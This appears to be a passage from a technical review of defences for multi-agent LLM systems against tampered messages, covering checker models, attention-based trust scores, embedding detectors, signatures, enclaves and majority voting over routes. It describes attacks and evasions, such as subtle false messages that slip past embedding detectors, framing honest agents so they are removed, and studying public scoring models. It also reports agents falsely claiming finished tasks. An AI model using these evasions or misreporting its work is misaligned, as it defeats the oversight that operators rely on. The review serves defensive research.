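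Giving the checker a better model may not help much. When the researchers replaced its model with GPT-4o and then with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAST escaped detection at only slightly different rates. Giving the agents those models had a larger effect, although the paper describes the drops in MAST's success rate as marginal. On MMLU questions with the agents in a chain, for example, the success rate fell from 81.6 per cent with Llama to 63.7 per cent with GPT-4o.

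### Does the checker detect commands or falsehoods?

The escape rates in the table rise as the messages become less forceful. The checker caught most messages that pressed the victim to refuse its task, and missed most plain errors. This suggests it may respond more to commanding language than to false content. A command to stop work is also irrelevant to the task and out of character for the sender, two signs the checker had to look for. It would have had to solve part of the problem itself to spot a plain error.

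Other studies partly support the idea. Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in a paper on a different defence described below, tested a reviewing agent that reads messages between agents and corrects them before delivery. The reviewer cut the share of compromised agents from 41–48 per cent to 13–18 per cent when attackers hid malicious instructions in the agents' tool results. But when attackers spread misleading answers to mathematics problems, the share of compromised agents rose with the reviewer, from 23–27 per cent to 39–42 per cent. The two attacks differ in how they enter the system as well as in their wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

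Evidence about agents' own false claims supports the same conclusion. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce they have finished a task when they haven't. Language models judging the agents' records tended to reward the style of these announcements. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge, for the same amount of human review.

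An experiment by He, Dai and colleagues, whose trust-scoring system the previous section mentioned, points the other way. They asked a language model to rate messages on six qualities, including factual accuracy and logical consistency. It caught 53 to 68 per cent of the original attack's denial-of-service messages and 55 to 67 per cent of AutoInject's errors, so it caught plain errors about as often as messages pressing an agent to refuse. Asking the checker about accuracy, and not just about malice or relevance, may therefore make it less dependent on tone. None of these studies tested this directly by presenting the same false claim once as an order and once as an ordinary report.

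### A strict judge and its false alarms

*MIRROR* tested a language-model judge as an alternative to its own defence. The judge reduced the attack's success to nearly zero, but the judge's false-positive rate depended heavily on the framework.

| Tasks | False positives in AutoGen | False positives in CAMEL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| MBPP programming | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval programming | 0.0% | 40.9% |

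The judge recognises attacks in CAMEL less well than the low success rates suggest. An attack succeeded only if it made the final output incorrect, so a judge that blocked everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero. *MIRROR* attributes part of the judge's result to overcautious blocking.

The study does not explain why the frameworks differ. One possibility, which it did not test, is that CAMEL's agents role-play a user who gives orders and an assistant who follows them, so many of their unaltered messages are commands. A judge that associates commands with attacks would flag these messages.

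In a separate test on MetaGPT, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as the system needed without protection, and only partly stopped the attack. The near-zero attack success rates come from different experiments, so they don't show that using 35 times as many tokens gives nearly complete protection.

Even a modest false-positive rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose an interceptor alters 1 output in every 1,000 and the judge always catches it. At a false-positive rate of 44.2 per cent, the judge also blocks

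0.442 × 999 ≈ 442 honest outputs

The operator would have to examine 443 blocked outputs to find the one altered output. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last rate is invented for comparison.

| False-positive rate | Honest outputs blocked | Chance that a blocked output is the altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 44.2% | 442 | 0.2% |
| 40.9% | 409 | 0.2% |
| 10.2% | 102 | 1.0% |
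| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

The judge would need a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand for half of its alarms to be real. The zeros for AutoGen do not establish a rate that low, because HumanEval has only 164 problems. A judge with a true rate of 1.8 per cent would still pass all 164 honest outputs about one time in 20, yet it would block 18 honest outputs for every altered one.

An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to them in ways other than blocking. Yan and colleagues suggest having several agents confirm any action with serious consequences before the system takes it. They also suggest that an agent cite the messages behind its decision, so that a simple program can check whether those messages support it. In the library example, the second agent would accurately cite the message that gives 84 guests, but the number would still be false. This check therefore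 works best against conclusions with no basis in the messages received.

### Trust scores based on attention

He, Dai and colleagues examine a language model's internal computations for signs of trouble instead of prompting it for a verdict. When a model processes text, it assigns weights, called attention, that set how much each earlier token influences the next step. A model computes many sets of these weights at once, in parts called heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads in each.

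Their method, A-Trust, scores a message in four steps:

1. A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B reads a description of an honest agent, the task, the earlier messages and the new message.
2. For each head, the method combines the weights that the last token gives to the *n* tokens of the new message into a geometric mean, (α₁ × α₂ × … × α*ₙ*)^(1/*n*).
3. It averages the results over all layers, which leaves 32 numbers, one for each head position.
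4. Six small statistical models turn these numbers into probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.

If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system withholds the message. He and colleagues built a collection of more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had exactly one of the six faults. They trained each model on 1,500 messages with the fault it detects and 1,500 without it. Faulty messages generally received more attention than sound ones, and different faults activated different attention heads.

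The method is weakest at judging facts. On messages from the collection, the factual model caught 91 per cent of false messages but also flagged 33 per cent of the others. The other five models each wrongly flagged at most 10 per cent. The full system therefore sends doubtful factual cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with Google Search. A search might settle a claim about physics, but not one about how many names are on the library's sign-up list.

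In tests on CAMEL, A-Trust caught 80 to 87 per cent of the original attack's denial-of-service messages and 83 to 90 per cent of AutoInject's. It took 0.41 seconds per message, while the language model that rated the same six qualities took 11.71 seconds. The denial-of-service attack's success rate fell from 73.5–94.6 per cent to 14.1–24.8 per cent.

A-Trust also flagged 6.7 to 9.6 per cent of messages in honest runs, counting only tasks that the system solved correctly. If each task needs ten messages, and each message has an independent 7 per cent chance of a false alarm, about half of honest tasks will lose at least one message. The paper says that accuracy in honest runs falls by less than 2 percentage points, but its results show errors rising by 0.8 to 4.1 points, and by more than 2 points in six of the 12 settings.

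The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent with violations in more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 tasks. He and colleagues report that this policy identified every malicious agent and removed no honest agent in runs without an attack. It reduced the original attack's success rate to between 0.8 and 2.5 per cent.

But no agent is malicious in the original attack, so the policy stops it by removing an innocent one. If the operator then puts a replacement on the same link, the interceptor can start again. An interceptor could even get an agent removed on purpose by sending obvious nonsense in that agent's name.

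He and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the scoring but do not test against any. They argue that an attacker would need access to the system's scores to learn how to avoid detection, which they consider unrealistic. That underestimates the risk, because the scoring model is public and the researchers have posted their code and training data, so an attacker could study a copy.

### When false messages resemble honest ones

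Another group of checkers compares messages by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. G-Safeguard combines the embeddings with the pattern of links among the agents, looks for messages that stand out, and cuts off the agents that sent them. GUARDIAN does the same with a record of how the conversation changes from round to round.

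Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, a paper at the ICML conference, showed why a detector can score well in tests and still miss subtle attacks. Suppose it gives each embedding *h* a score *s*(*h*) and accepts the message if the score is zero or higher. Every honest message scores at least γ, and the score can fall by at most *L* for each unit of distance. A false message at distance *d* from an honest one then scores at least

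γ − *Ld*

If honest messages score at least γ and the score falls by at most *L* per unit of distance, the detector must accept every false message within γ/*L* of an honest one. With γ = 2 and *L* = 4, for example, it accepts anything within half a unit. Training on crude attacks can enlarge this region, because when bad messages lie far from honest ones, the detector can separate them with a wide margin γ without learning where honest text ends.

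The researchers tried three attacks that keep false messages close to honest ones. A malicious agent shifted its position gradually, added a short instruction to a mostly sensible message, or stirred up disagreement so that honest messages became more varied. Messages with the added instruction were an average distance of 0.156 from honest ones. Honest messages that supported different answers were slightly further apart, at 0.162. A detector strict enough to catch the false messages by distance alone would therefore often flag honest agents for disagreeing.

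The table shows the system's accuracy on MMLU questions with agents based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Crude attack | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual shift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Short instruction | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

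G-Safeguard doubled the system's accuracy under the crude attack but lowered it when the attacker added a short instruction. GUARDIAN lowered accuracy under all three subtle attacks. But G-Safeguard improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with all three models in the study.

The last column of the table shows the researchers' own alternative, which uses the sending model's uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token, and its entropy,

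*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

measures how evenly it spreads those probabilities. If the model is certain of one token, the entropy is zero. If it hesitates between two equally likely tokens, the entropy is about 0.69. The defence averages the highest values in a message and either blocks messages with low confidence or attaches the score so that the receiving agent can give them less weight.

This defence doesn't transfer easily to a tampered link. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls an agent, so the uncertainty comes from the model that wrote the false message. An interceptor replaces the text after an honest model has written it, so the honest model's confidence score describes a message the receiver never sees. If the score travels with the text, the interceptor can change that too.

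Without blocking, both signals got worse at picking out the subtle attacks between the first and third rounds. The embedding signal's score fell from 0.60 to 0.50, and the confidence signal's fell from 0.83 to 0.55. If 1 means perfect separation, a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The scores fell because honest agents had begun to repeat what the attacker told them, which made their messages look like the attacker's.

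*SAIGuard* (2026) tries to act before this mixing begins. It simulates how a message would affect the agents over several rounds, compares the result with patterns from clean runs, and intervenes before delivery if the difference is too large. Early action also matters because finding the cause afterwards can't undo some kinds of damage, such as an agent leaking private information through a tool.

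### Tracing an error back to its source

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, try to repair the damage after it has spread. Bingyu Yan, the lead author, also led the work on MAST. The defence lets the agents work for three rounds and then goes through their records:

1. It draws a graph with one point for each agent in each round. Lines connect an agent's successive states and show which messages each agent used.
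2. A small neural network estimates the risk at each point from the agent's response alone.
3. Starting from the three riskiest points, a language model called the inspector explores the neighbouring ones. It can read the messages an agent received, its memory and its tool results, and it decides when to stop.
4. Another language model checks each suspicious point and identifies whether the problem came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself.
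5. The system corrects the earliest harmful points and reruns every later step that depended on them.

The researchers tested four topologies with misleading answers, malicious tool results and false memories. The share of compromised agents fell from 23.3–56.3 per cent to 5.0–21.0 per cent. The share of tasks in which the system withstood the attack rose from 43.3–76.7 per cent to 75.0–96.7 per cent.

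Much of this improvement comes from the inspector's wider view. When the researchers limited the inspector to the agents' responses in a random topology, the share of compromised agents rose from 7.3 to 23.0 per cent under tool attacks and from 7.7 to 25.7 per cent under memory attacks. Four language-model checkers that looked only at individual messages or states also did worse. The best of them, Qwen3Guard, left 19.7 per cent of agents compromised under tool attacks and 22.0 per cent under memory attacks.

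Repair also worked better than cutting off suspicious agents. The system withstood 96.7 per cent of tool attacks when it corrected the source and reran later steps, but 86.7 per cent when it removed the suspicious parts. In one published example, the three highest risk scores went to honest agents that the attackers had misled. The inspector still identified every real source, but also wrongly flagged one innocent agent, and the rerun produced the correct answer.

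*PropGuard* did not test altered links. Rerunning the later steps as a repair might not stop an interceptor, who could also change the new messages on the same link. The repair would need to send the messages by another route or check that they had not been changed.

An ordinary program could use the records that *PropGuard* collects to detect a tampered link more simply than its language models do. The records contain the response each agent wrote and the messages each agent received, so the program could compare what was sent over every link with what arrived, without judging whether either version was plausible. It would need records that the interceptor cannot change.

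## Do encryption and signatures stop the rewriting?

Signatures stop undetected rewriting if the sender's software signs the whole message and the receiver's software rejects anything that fails the check. Encrypting each connection is not enough, because a relay decrypts the message and can change it before encrypting it again. In tests by Luo and colleagues, signatures exposed every change that a malicious relay made to a model's commands, and added about three milliseconds per response. But a compromised agent can still sign malicious messages, and the A2A protocol does not require agents to sign their messages.

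### How an agent signs a message

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and makes signatures with it. Anyone who has the matching public key can check those signatures but cannot produce new ones. When the first agent in the town library sends its count, the process has four steps:

1. The first agent's software fixes the exact bytes of the message. Two programs can write the same data with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces, so both ends have to agree on one form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard, sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and writes each number in only one way.
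2. The software computes a digest of those bytes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, always produces 256 bits, however long the message is. Changing 48 to 84 gives a completely different digest, and there is no known practical way to find two messages with the same one.
3. The software signs the digest with the private key and sends the signature along with the message.
4. The second agent's software puts the message it received into the agreed form, computes the digest again and checks the signature against it with the first agent's public key.

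In symbols, the sender computes

σ = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and the receiver accepts the message *m′* only if Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), σ) succeeds. If an interceptor has changed "48 guests" to "84 guests", *H*(*m′*) differs from *H*(*m*), the check fails and the software discards the message.

The altered text never reaches the second agent's model, so it no longer matters how persuasive the interceptor is. The model still receives genuine messages, and it may trust a verified sender too much or too little.

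The receiver needs to know the sender's public key and that the sender signs every message, and the interceptor must not be able to change either piece of information. If the key arrives over the same link as the messages, the interceptor can substitute its own key and sign any message. If the receiver doesn't know that the sender always signs, the interceptor can delete the signature, change the text and pass it off as an ordinary unsigned message.

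### Why the signature has to cover more than the text

Suppose the first agent signs only the words "48 guests". The interceptor can't change them, but it can save the signed message and deliver it somewhere else, where it will still pass the signature check. The table shows what each missing detail makes possible.

| Left out of the signature | What the interceptor can do with the signed "48 guests" |
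|---|---|
| Sender | Present it as another agent's count, if one service signs for several agents with the same key |
| Recipient | Deliver it to an agent at another library that is waiting for its own count |
| Conversation | Deliver it again next month, when 90 people have signed up |
| Sequence number | Deliver it again after the first agent has corrected the count to 52 |

The first agent therefore signs the sender, recipient, conversation and message number together with the text: from the first agent, to the second agent, June reading, message 1, "48 guests". The second agent's software checks that its agent is the named recipient, that the conversation is the current one and that 1 is the next number it expects. If a message is missing, the software can detect the gap in the numbers when a later one arrives. No later message follows the last one, so the receiver also needs a deadline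 to detect its loss.

Some protocols use a timestamp and a random number instead. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes one in which the receiver by default rejects messages more than five minutes old and stores the random numbers it has already accepted. If the receiver restarts and loses that record, it rejects everything signed before the restart.

This stops the interceptor from delivering a message twice, but not from delivering it late. If the interceptor holds back "48 guests" and delivers it three minutes later, after "52 guests" has arrived, both messages pass because each is new to the receiver. The receiving software would have to compare the signed timestamps to determine which count is current.

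### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed the text, but not that the text is true. As Ghosh points out, a lying agent can sign its lie with its own key.

The adversary may also be able to use the key without stealing it. Malicious code inside the agents' program, such as the code in the two poisoned LiteLLM versions, could call the signing function on a false message. Moving the key to a separate service makes it harder to copy, but the service will still sign what a compromised agent submits. A malicious router can also get a false message signed by altering the model's answer before it reaches the agent, which then signs it as if it were genuine.

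Signatures also cannot guarantee that a message is delivered. An interceptor that only wants the system to fail can damage every message so that the receiver rejects them all. But with signatures, the operator at least sees a series of failed checks instead of a plausible but wrong order.

### Signing only the commands

Luo and colleagues built a signing scheme, sign-c, for the link between a model and an agent. Honest relays often reformat the model's responses, so a signature over the original bytes of a whole response would often fail even though nobody had changed what the agent will do.

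Sign-c therefore signs only the parts that trigger actions. These are the tool calls, with their order, names and arguments, and the field that states why the model stopped. A gateway in front of the model signs them, and a small program beside the agent, called a shim, checks them before the agent acts. The signature covers

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *s* is the session, *t* the turn within it, *q* the agent's request and *c* the commands in the response. The function κ puts each of them into a standard form that stays the same when a relay reorders fields. Because the request is part of *b*, a relay cannot answer one request with the signed response to another. The shim also signs the agent's requests, and the gateway checks them.

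The shim either comes with the gateway's public key and the rule that traffic on this route must be signed, or fetches both directly from the provider's own web domain. The check then fails if a relay removes the signature, forges one or redirects the request to a different model. The relay can still refuse to forward the traffic, but the user will notice.

The researchers replayed 411 tampered coding responses from their earlier attacks. The shim rejected all of them and accepted all the matching originals, without having to evaluate the code. The best content-based detector, a filter that looks for improbable text, caught 30 per cent of the changes on the APPS exercises and 9 per cent on the Django bugs. It missed most of the changes because the relay's code was valid and plausible.

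On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, tampering succeeded in 74.6 per cent of cases without protection and in none with sign-c. The shim also accepted all 694 honest responses it checked there. Agents with sign-c completed 80.9 per cent of their ordinary tasks, compared with 87.2 per cent for unprotected agents that nobody attacked. The paper does not explain this gap, but the difference is only about five tasks, so it may be due to chance.

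The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each response, or 0.0167 per cent of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to answer.

These results have two limits. First, Luo and colleagues ran the gateway themselves, and model providers do not yet sign their responses. If anyone other than the provider runs the gateway, that party can change a response before signing it. Second, the tests found no false rejections, but that finding covers only honest relays that reorder fields or change spacing. The tests did not include relays that reassemble a streamed response or translate between providers' formats, which a router may need to do when it offers many providers' models through one address.

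### Does this work for agents that exchange prose?

Sign-c leaves ordinary text unsigned, so it suits agents that act only on tool calls but not agents that act on the text they read. If the library's interceptor left every command untouched and added the false instruction about two chairs per guest, the signature would still be valid.

Agents that use tools can also run commands contained in the text of a response. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, has the agent write its actions as Python code. The relay's attack succeeded against it 14.5 per cent of the time when the malicious action was a separate tool call, and 50.1 per cent when Luo and colleagues moved that action into the code itself. This shows what could happen if a system signed only the tool calls and the agent also ran code from the rest of the response, although the experiment did not test sign-c. Luo and colleagues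 accept that their standard form would have to cover that code as well.

Agents that exchange prose therefore have to sign all of it. In the sign-c experiments, signing the prose made the shim reject every response that an honest relay had reformatted. This is probably less of a problem between agents, because a message broker rarely needs to change the text it carries and its operator can configure it not to. The developer also often owns both agents and can give them keys without a model provider's cooperation.

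Signing everything is harder when an intermediary is supposed to change the text, for example by translating or shortening it. The original signature isn't valid for the new version, so the intermediary has to sign that version itself. The same applies to an agent that draws a conclusion from someone else's message. The library's third agent can verify that the second agent wrote "hire 18 chairs", but it can't verify the count behind that figure unless the second agent forwards the first agent's signed message.

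Whether sign-c protects a conversation between agents depends partly on how they send messages. If an agent sends a message by calling a tool, the text is one of the tool's arguments, so the signature covers it. But if the software copies the model's reply to the next agent, the text is ordinary prose and a router can change it.

End-to-end encryption could close this gap. Sign-c has an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message between the shim and the gateway, leaving only details such as the model's name readable. It uses authenticated encryption, which hides the content and detects changes to it, so it should protect the prose too. Two agents could encrypt their messages to each other in the same way. The drawback is that a relay could no longer reformat the encrypted part.

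Authenticated encryption also normally relies on a secret that both ends share, so either of them could have produced a given message. The receiver can still identify the sender by ruling out the messages it wrote itself, but a third agent or a later reviewer cannot tell from the encryption alone which of the two wrote "48 guests". A signature can show who wrote it, because only the sender holds the private key.

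### Messages that carry evidence

Ghosh's proof-carrying messages (PCM) protocol, published in October 2026, addresses the sender's honesty. Suppose an agent asks another to refund 120 dollars and says Alice has approved refunds of up to 200 dollars for this order. A signature would show who made that statement. PCM also requires a record of the approval from a service that the requesting agent does not control.

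1. The agent submits each tool call to this service, called the signer. The signer holds all the keys and keeps a log that the agent cannot write to.
2. For calls that matter, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If the agent runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. When the agent sends a message, it attaches the log records that support its claims. The signer signs the whole message, including the sender, the recipient and the records.
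4. The receiver checks the signature and the records without contacting the signer, and sorts the claims into proven, unproven and failed. What the agent reports about itself is never enough to prove a claim.

The log uses a Merkle tree, which lets the receiver check a single record without downloading the rest. The signer combines the digests of the records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest represents the whole log, and signs that digest. To show that a record belongs to the log, the sender supplies the partner digest at each level, which takes about log₂ *n* digests for a log of *n* records, or 20 for a million records.

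PCM also limits what an agent may ask for. A permission has to start with a named person's approval and expires within 24 hours. An agent can pass it on only if the new permission is no wider than the old one. For example, an agent that may request refunds of up to $200 could let another agent request up to $150, but not $250.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of which contained some kind of lie. The table's results for the other protocols come from Ghosh's models of their specifications, not from the working products.

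| Protocol | Lies accepted |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 100% |
| Six existing protocols, each on its own | 70.8–100% |
| Three of those protocols combined | 51.3% |
| PCM | 1.4% |

The 1.4 per cent is 10 messages, all of which relied on outdated evidence. The sender cited a set of software tests that had passed, but someone had since changed the code and the tests then failed. PCM can prove that something happened but can't prove that the result still holds.

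The receiver rejected 626 of the other lies and accepted 76 with a warning that they were unproven. If the receiving agent ignored that warning, 86 of the 712 lies (12 per cent) would get through. The result therefore depends on whether the receiving system treats an unproven claim as only one agent's word.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a record proves. Because an agent names its own tool calls, an agent using an early draft of PCM could give a harmless file-reading call a name that suggested an approved refund, have a person approve the call, and then present that approval as permission for the refund. The final version links each approval to the exact call the person saw.

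So far, PCM can prove only four kinds of claim: that certain tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent contacted a particular server, and that it wrote a particular file. It cannot prove how many names are on a sign-up list. The signature would stop an interceptor from changing "48 guests", but the second agent would still have to trust the first agent's count.

The signer is also a single point of failure, because the evidence is worthless if an adversary controls the signer or obtains its key. Ghosh further assumes that the programs running the tools report truthfully and that nobody can impersonate the people who give approvals.

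When agents send PCM messages over A2A, the signature covers only one part of the A2A message. An interceptor could leave that part unchanged and add a paragraph of instructions beside it. The receiving software has to keep unsigned parts away from the model, or at least mark them clearly.

### Relays in protected hardware

Xie and colleagues leave the messages unsigned and try to make the relay itself trustworthy. Their June 2026 design, AEGIS, puts the part of a router that handles readable text inside an enclave, a region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter.

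1. Before sending any text, a program on the user's side asks the enclave for an attestation. This is a document signed by the hardware that contains a digest of the code in the enclave and the enclave's encryption key.
2. The program compares the digest with that of code the user has checked. If they match, it opens a TLS connection that ends inside the enclave.
3. The rest of the router, outside the enclave, chooses an account with the provider and supplies its credential without seeing the text.
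4. The enclave passes the request on unchanged to one of the destinations fixed in its code, and returns the response unchanged.

The researchers tried four attacks: changing commands, swapping software packages, attacking only under certain conditions and stealing credentials. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request. Unlike sign-c, which needs model providers to sign, AEGIS requires nothing new from them. It does need the router's operator to cooperate, and users have to refuse routers that cannot supply an attestation.

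An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone has to read it. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines and suggest that users have a coding agent review it. In a trial with ten planted flaws, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight, so a user who relied on the second could have approved a relay with two serious flaws.

The design also assumes that the hardware is sound, and it does not cover physical attacks on the machine or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as the processor's timing. The operator can still see each message's length and when it passes, and can block it. Protection ends where the enclave's own connection ends, so if an approved destination were another relay, that relay could read and change everything passing through it.

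A message broker between agents could run in an enclave in the same way. This would protect prose as well as commands, because the enclave carries every byte unchanged. Unlike AEGIS, though, a broker often has to store messages until the recipient is ready. Xie and colleagues note that when an enclave saves data on the operator's disk, the operator may be able to restore an older copy. The broker could then deliver old messages again, so the agents would still need sequence numbers. AEGIS has been tried only with model providers, not with agents at both ends.

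### What the A2A protocol requires

Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires production systems to use encrypted connections and servers to authenticate every request. Signatures on agent cards, the agents' published descriptions of themselves, are optional. A card "may" carry a signature, and a client "should" verify at least one signature before trusting the card.

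A2A messages have no signature field. The specification lists eight fields, including an identifier, the content and a role, which records only whether the client or the server sent the message. Developers could put a signature in the field for additional data, but both sides would have to agree on how to create and check it. An A2A system can therefore meet every requirement in the specification and still let a relay change a message unnoticed.

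A card's signature lets a client detect a change to the address in the card. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes an attack in which a forged card copies a trusted one except for the address. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies exactly how to sign a card and check the signature.

But the specification also allows a card to include the location of its public key. An attacker who replaces the whole card can sign the new one with their own key and include that key's location, and the signature will pass. Ghumare also notes that the signature shows that the card is intact, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

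Developers may have to turn these checks on themselves. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verification are separate options, and both are off by default, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. Signing a card doesn't help if clients never verify the signature.

### Which safeguard works against which adversary?

The table assumes that the keys are secret and that the receiver knows which public key belongs to whom. None of these safeguards can stop an adversary on the path from blocking messages.

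| Safeguard | Eavesdropper on the network | Dishonest relay | Compromised sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS on each connection | Stops reading and undetected changes | No protection, because the relay decrypts the text | No protection |
| Signature over the whole message, with sender, recipient, conversation and sequence number | Detects changes and replays, but does not hide the text | Detects changes and replays, but does not hide the text | No protection |
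| Authenticated encryption between the two agents | Stops reading and undetected changes | Stops both, except for the details the relay needs for delivery | No protection |
| Sign-c, signatures only | Detects changes to tool calls, but not to prose | Detects changes to tool calls, but not to prose | No protection |
| Proof-carrying messages | Detect changes and replays, but do not hide the text | Detect changes and replays, but do not hide the text | Expose many false claims of four kinds, but not outdated ones |
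| Relay in an enclave | Stops reading and undetected changes | Stops both, if the hardware is sound and the code is harmless | No protection |
| Signed A2A agent card | Detects a changed address, but not changed messages | Detects a changed address, but not changed messages | No protection |

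## Can messages be protected by sending them over several routes?

Sending a message over several routes can stop an interceptor from changing it, if the interceptor controls fewer than half of them. *MIRROR*, published in October 2026, does this without secret keys, and in its tests the attack never succeeded below that threshold. But all the test routes shared one backend, so the tests did not show whether real routes are independent enough for the method to work.

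The method is meant for agents that communicate through relays allowed to decrypt their messages, and for owners who do not want to manage signing keys. TLS does not prevent such relays from changing the messages.

### Three matching digests out of five

A route is a delivery path that the sender's software can address separately, such as a message broker, a gateway or a server region. *MIRROR* uses an odd number of routes, *k* = 2*t* + 1. It sends the full text over *t* + 1 of them and only a digest over the other *t*. With five routes, three carry the text and two carry just the digest. When the town library's first agent reports its count, the process has five steps:

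1. The agent's model writes "48 guests" once. The software puts the message into a fixed form, with a sequence number and a timestamp so that an old message won't match a new one.
2. The software computes the SHA-256 digest, which is 32 bytes long.
3. It sends the text and the digest over routes 1, 2 and 3, and the digest alone over routes 4 and 5.
4. The receiving software counts the digests that arrive within a time limit. A late route counts as having reported nothing.
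5. If at least three of the five routes report the same digest, the software takes the text from any route where the text produces that digest. Otherwise, it rejects the message.

Suppose an interceptor controls routes 1 and 4 and changes 48 to 84.

| Route | Text received | Digest received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hostile) | "84 guests" | Digest of "84 guests" |
| 2 | "48 guests" | Digest of "48 guests" |
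| 3 | "48 guests" | Digest of "48 guests" |
| 4 (hostile) | None | Digest of "84 guests" |
| 5 | None | Digest of "48 guests" |

The digest of "48 guests" has three votes, so the second agent receives the correct count and the software flags routes 1 and 4.

The digest alone doesn't prove that the text is unaltered because, unlike with a signature, anyone can compute it without a secret key. On route 1, the altered text matches its digest, so the receiver discovers the change only because three other routes deliver something different.

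The digest still saves bandwidth, since a 2,000-byte message takes 6,160 bytes over the five routes instead of more than 10,000. It also prevents a hostile route from delivering a different text once a digest has won the vote.

### Why a majority is enough

Let *c* be the number of routes the interceptor controls. The theorem in *MIRROR* states that if *c* < *k*/2, the receiver will not accept an altered message, except with negligible probability, and can recover the original without asking the model again. It assumes that both agents are honest, that honest routes deliver identical bytes, and that nobody can find a second message with the same digest as a given one. With five routes, of which at most two are hostile, the proof runs as follows:

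1. At least three routes are honest, and all of them report the digest of the genuine message, *H*(*m*). That is a majority.
2. The interceptor can put a different digest on at most two routes, so no other digest can win.
3. The interceptor could still send an altered text *m′* and claim that it belongs to the winning digest. The receiver would accept it only if *H*(*m′*) = *H*(*m*), which the assumption about digests rules out.
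4. Three routes carry the text and at most two are hostile, so at least one delivers the genuine text.

If the interceptor controls three of the five routes, it has the majority. At least one of those three carries text, since only two of the five routes don't, so the receiver accepts the altered message. The software then flags the other two routes because their messages don't match the majority.

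This kind of vote is much older than language-model agents. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* (Desmedt and Wang, 2018) describes the same vote for networks where an adversary controls *c* of the intermediate machines. The vote works with 2*c* + 1 paths that share no intermediate machine, and an earlier proof cited in the paper shows that 2*c* paths are too few. For example, with two paths and one hostile machine, if the receiver gets 48 from one path and 84 from the other, it cannot tell which is right.

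### Five routes through one provider

Five routes, or even 101, give no protection if they all go through one dishonest provider, which can change every copy. The theorem therefore needs a stricter condition when routes share a provider, a region or an administrator. The operator has to group the routes by what they share and assume that an adversary who takes over a group controls all of its routes. The guarantee holds only if the groups the adversary takes over together contain fewer than half of all the routes.

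| Routes per provider | Safe if any one provider is hostile? | Safe if any two are hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Does not apply |
| 3, 1, 1 | No, because one provider has a majority | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | Yes | No, because any two have at least three routes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Yes |

An operator can check this condition before sending any messages, but only if it knows what the providers share. If the two larger providers in the 2, 2, 1 split both resell the same company's infrastructure, the real split is 4, 1, and that company can forge any message. This could easily happen, since there are reseller chains among model routers.

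### How can an operator tell whether routes are independent?

An operator often can't tell from the outside whether two routes share an intermediary. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file stopped most of the core traffic at Cloudflare, which delivers other companies' websites. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT among the affected services and reports problems with Claude too. The outage involved no tampering, but it revealed an intermediary that these services shared. According to Cloudflare (2025), requests to its customers' sites first reach Cloudflare's own TLS layer. Two brokers that both use Cloudflare this way would therefore belong in one group, even if they were competitors.

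Simultaneous failures do not always share a cause. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down that day, and Cloudflare concluded that this was a coincidence. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a less clear case from 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems within a few hours. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI reported an outage at a computing centre that also served partners. Public information did not show whether the failures were connected.

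Schemes that split a secret key across several network paths face the same difficulty. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (Bertino, Kompella and colleagues, 2026) says that assumptions of independent paths "rarely hold" in mobile networks or cloud providers and are hard to validate in practice.

The companies that issue website certificates already use a related method on a large scale. Before issuing a certificate, they check that the applicant controls the domain, and attackers have fooled this check by hijacking internet routes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) requires them to repeat the check from several places on the internet. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) reports that one extra location raised the chance of catching a localised attack from 61 to 84 per cent.

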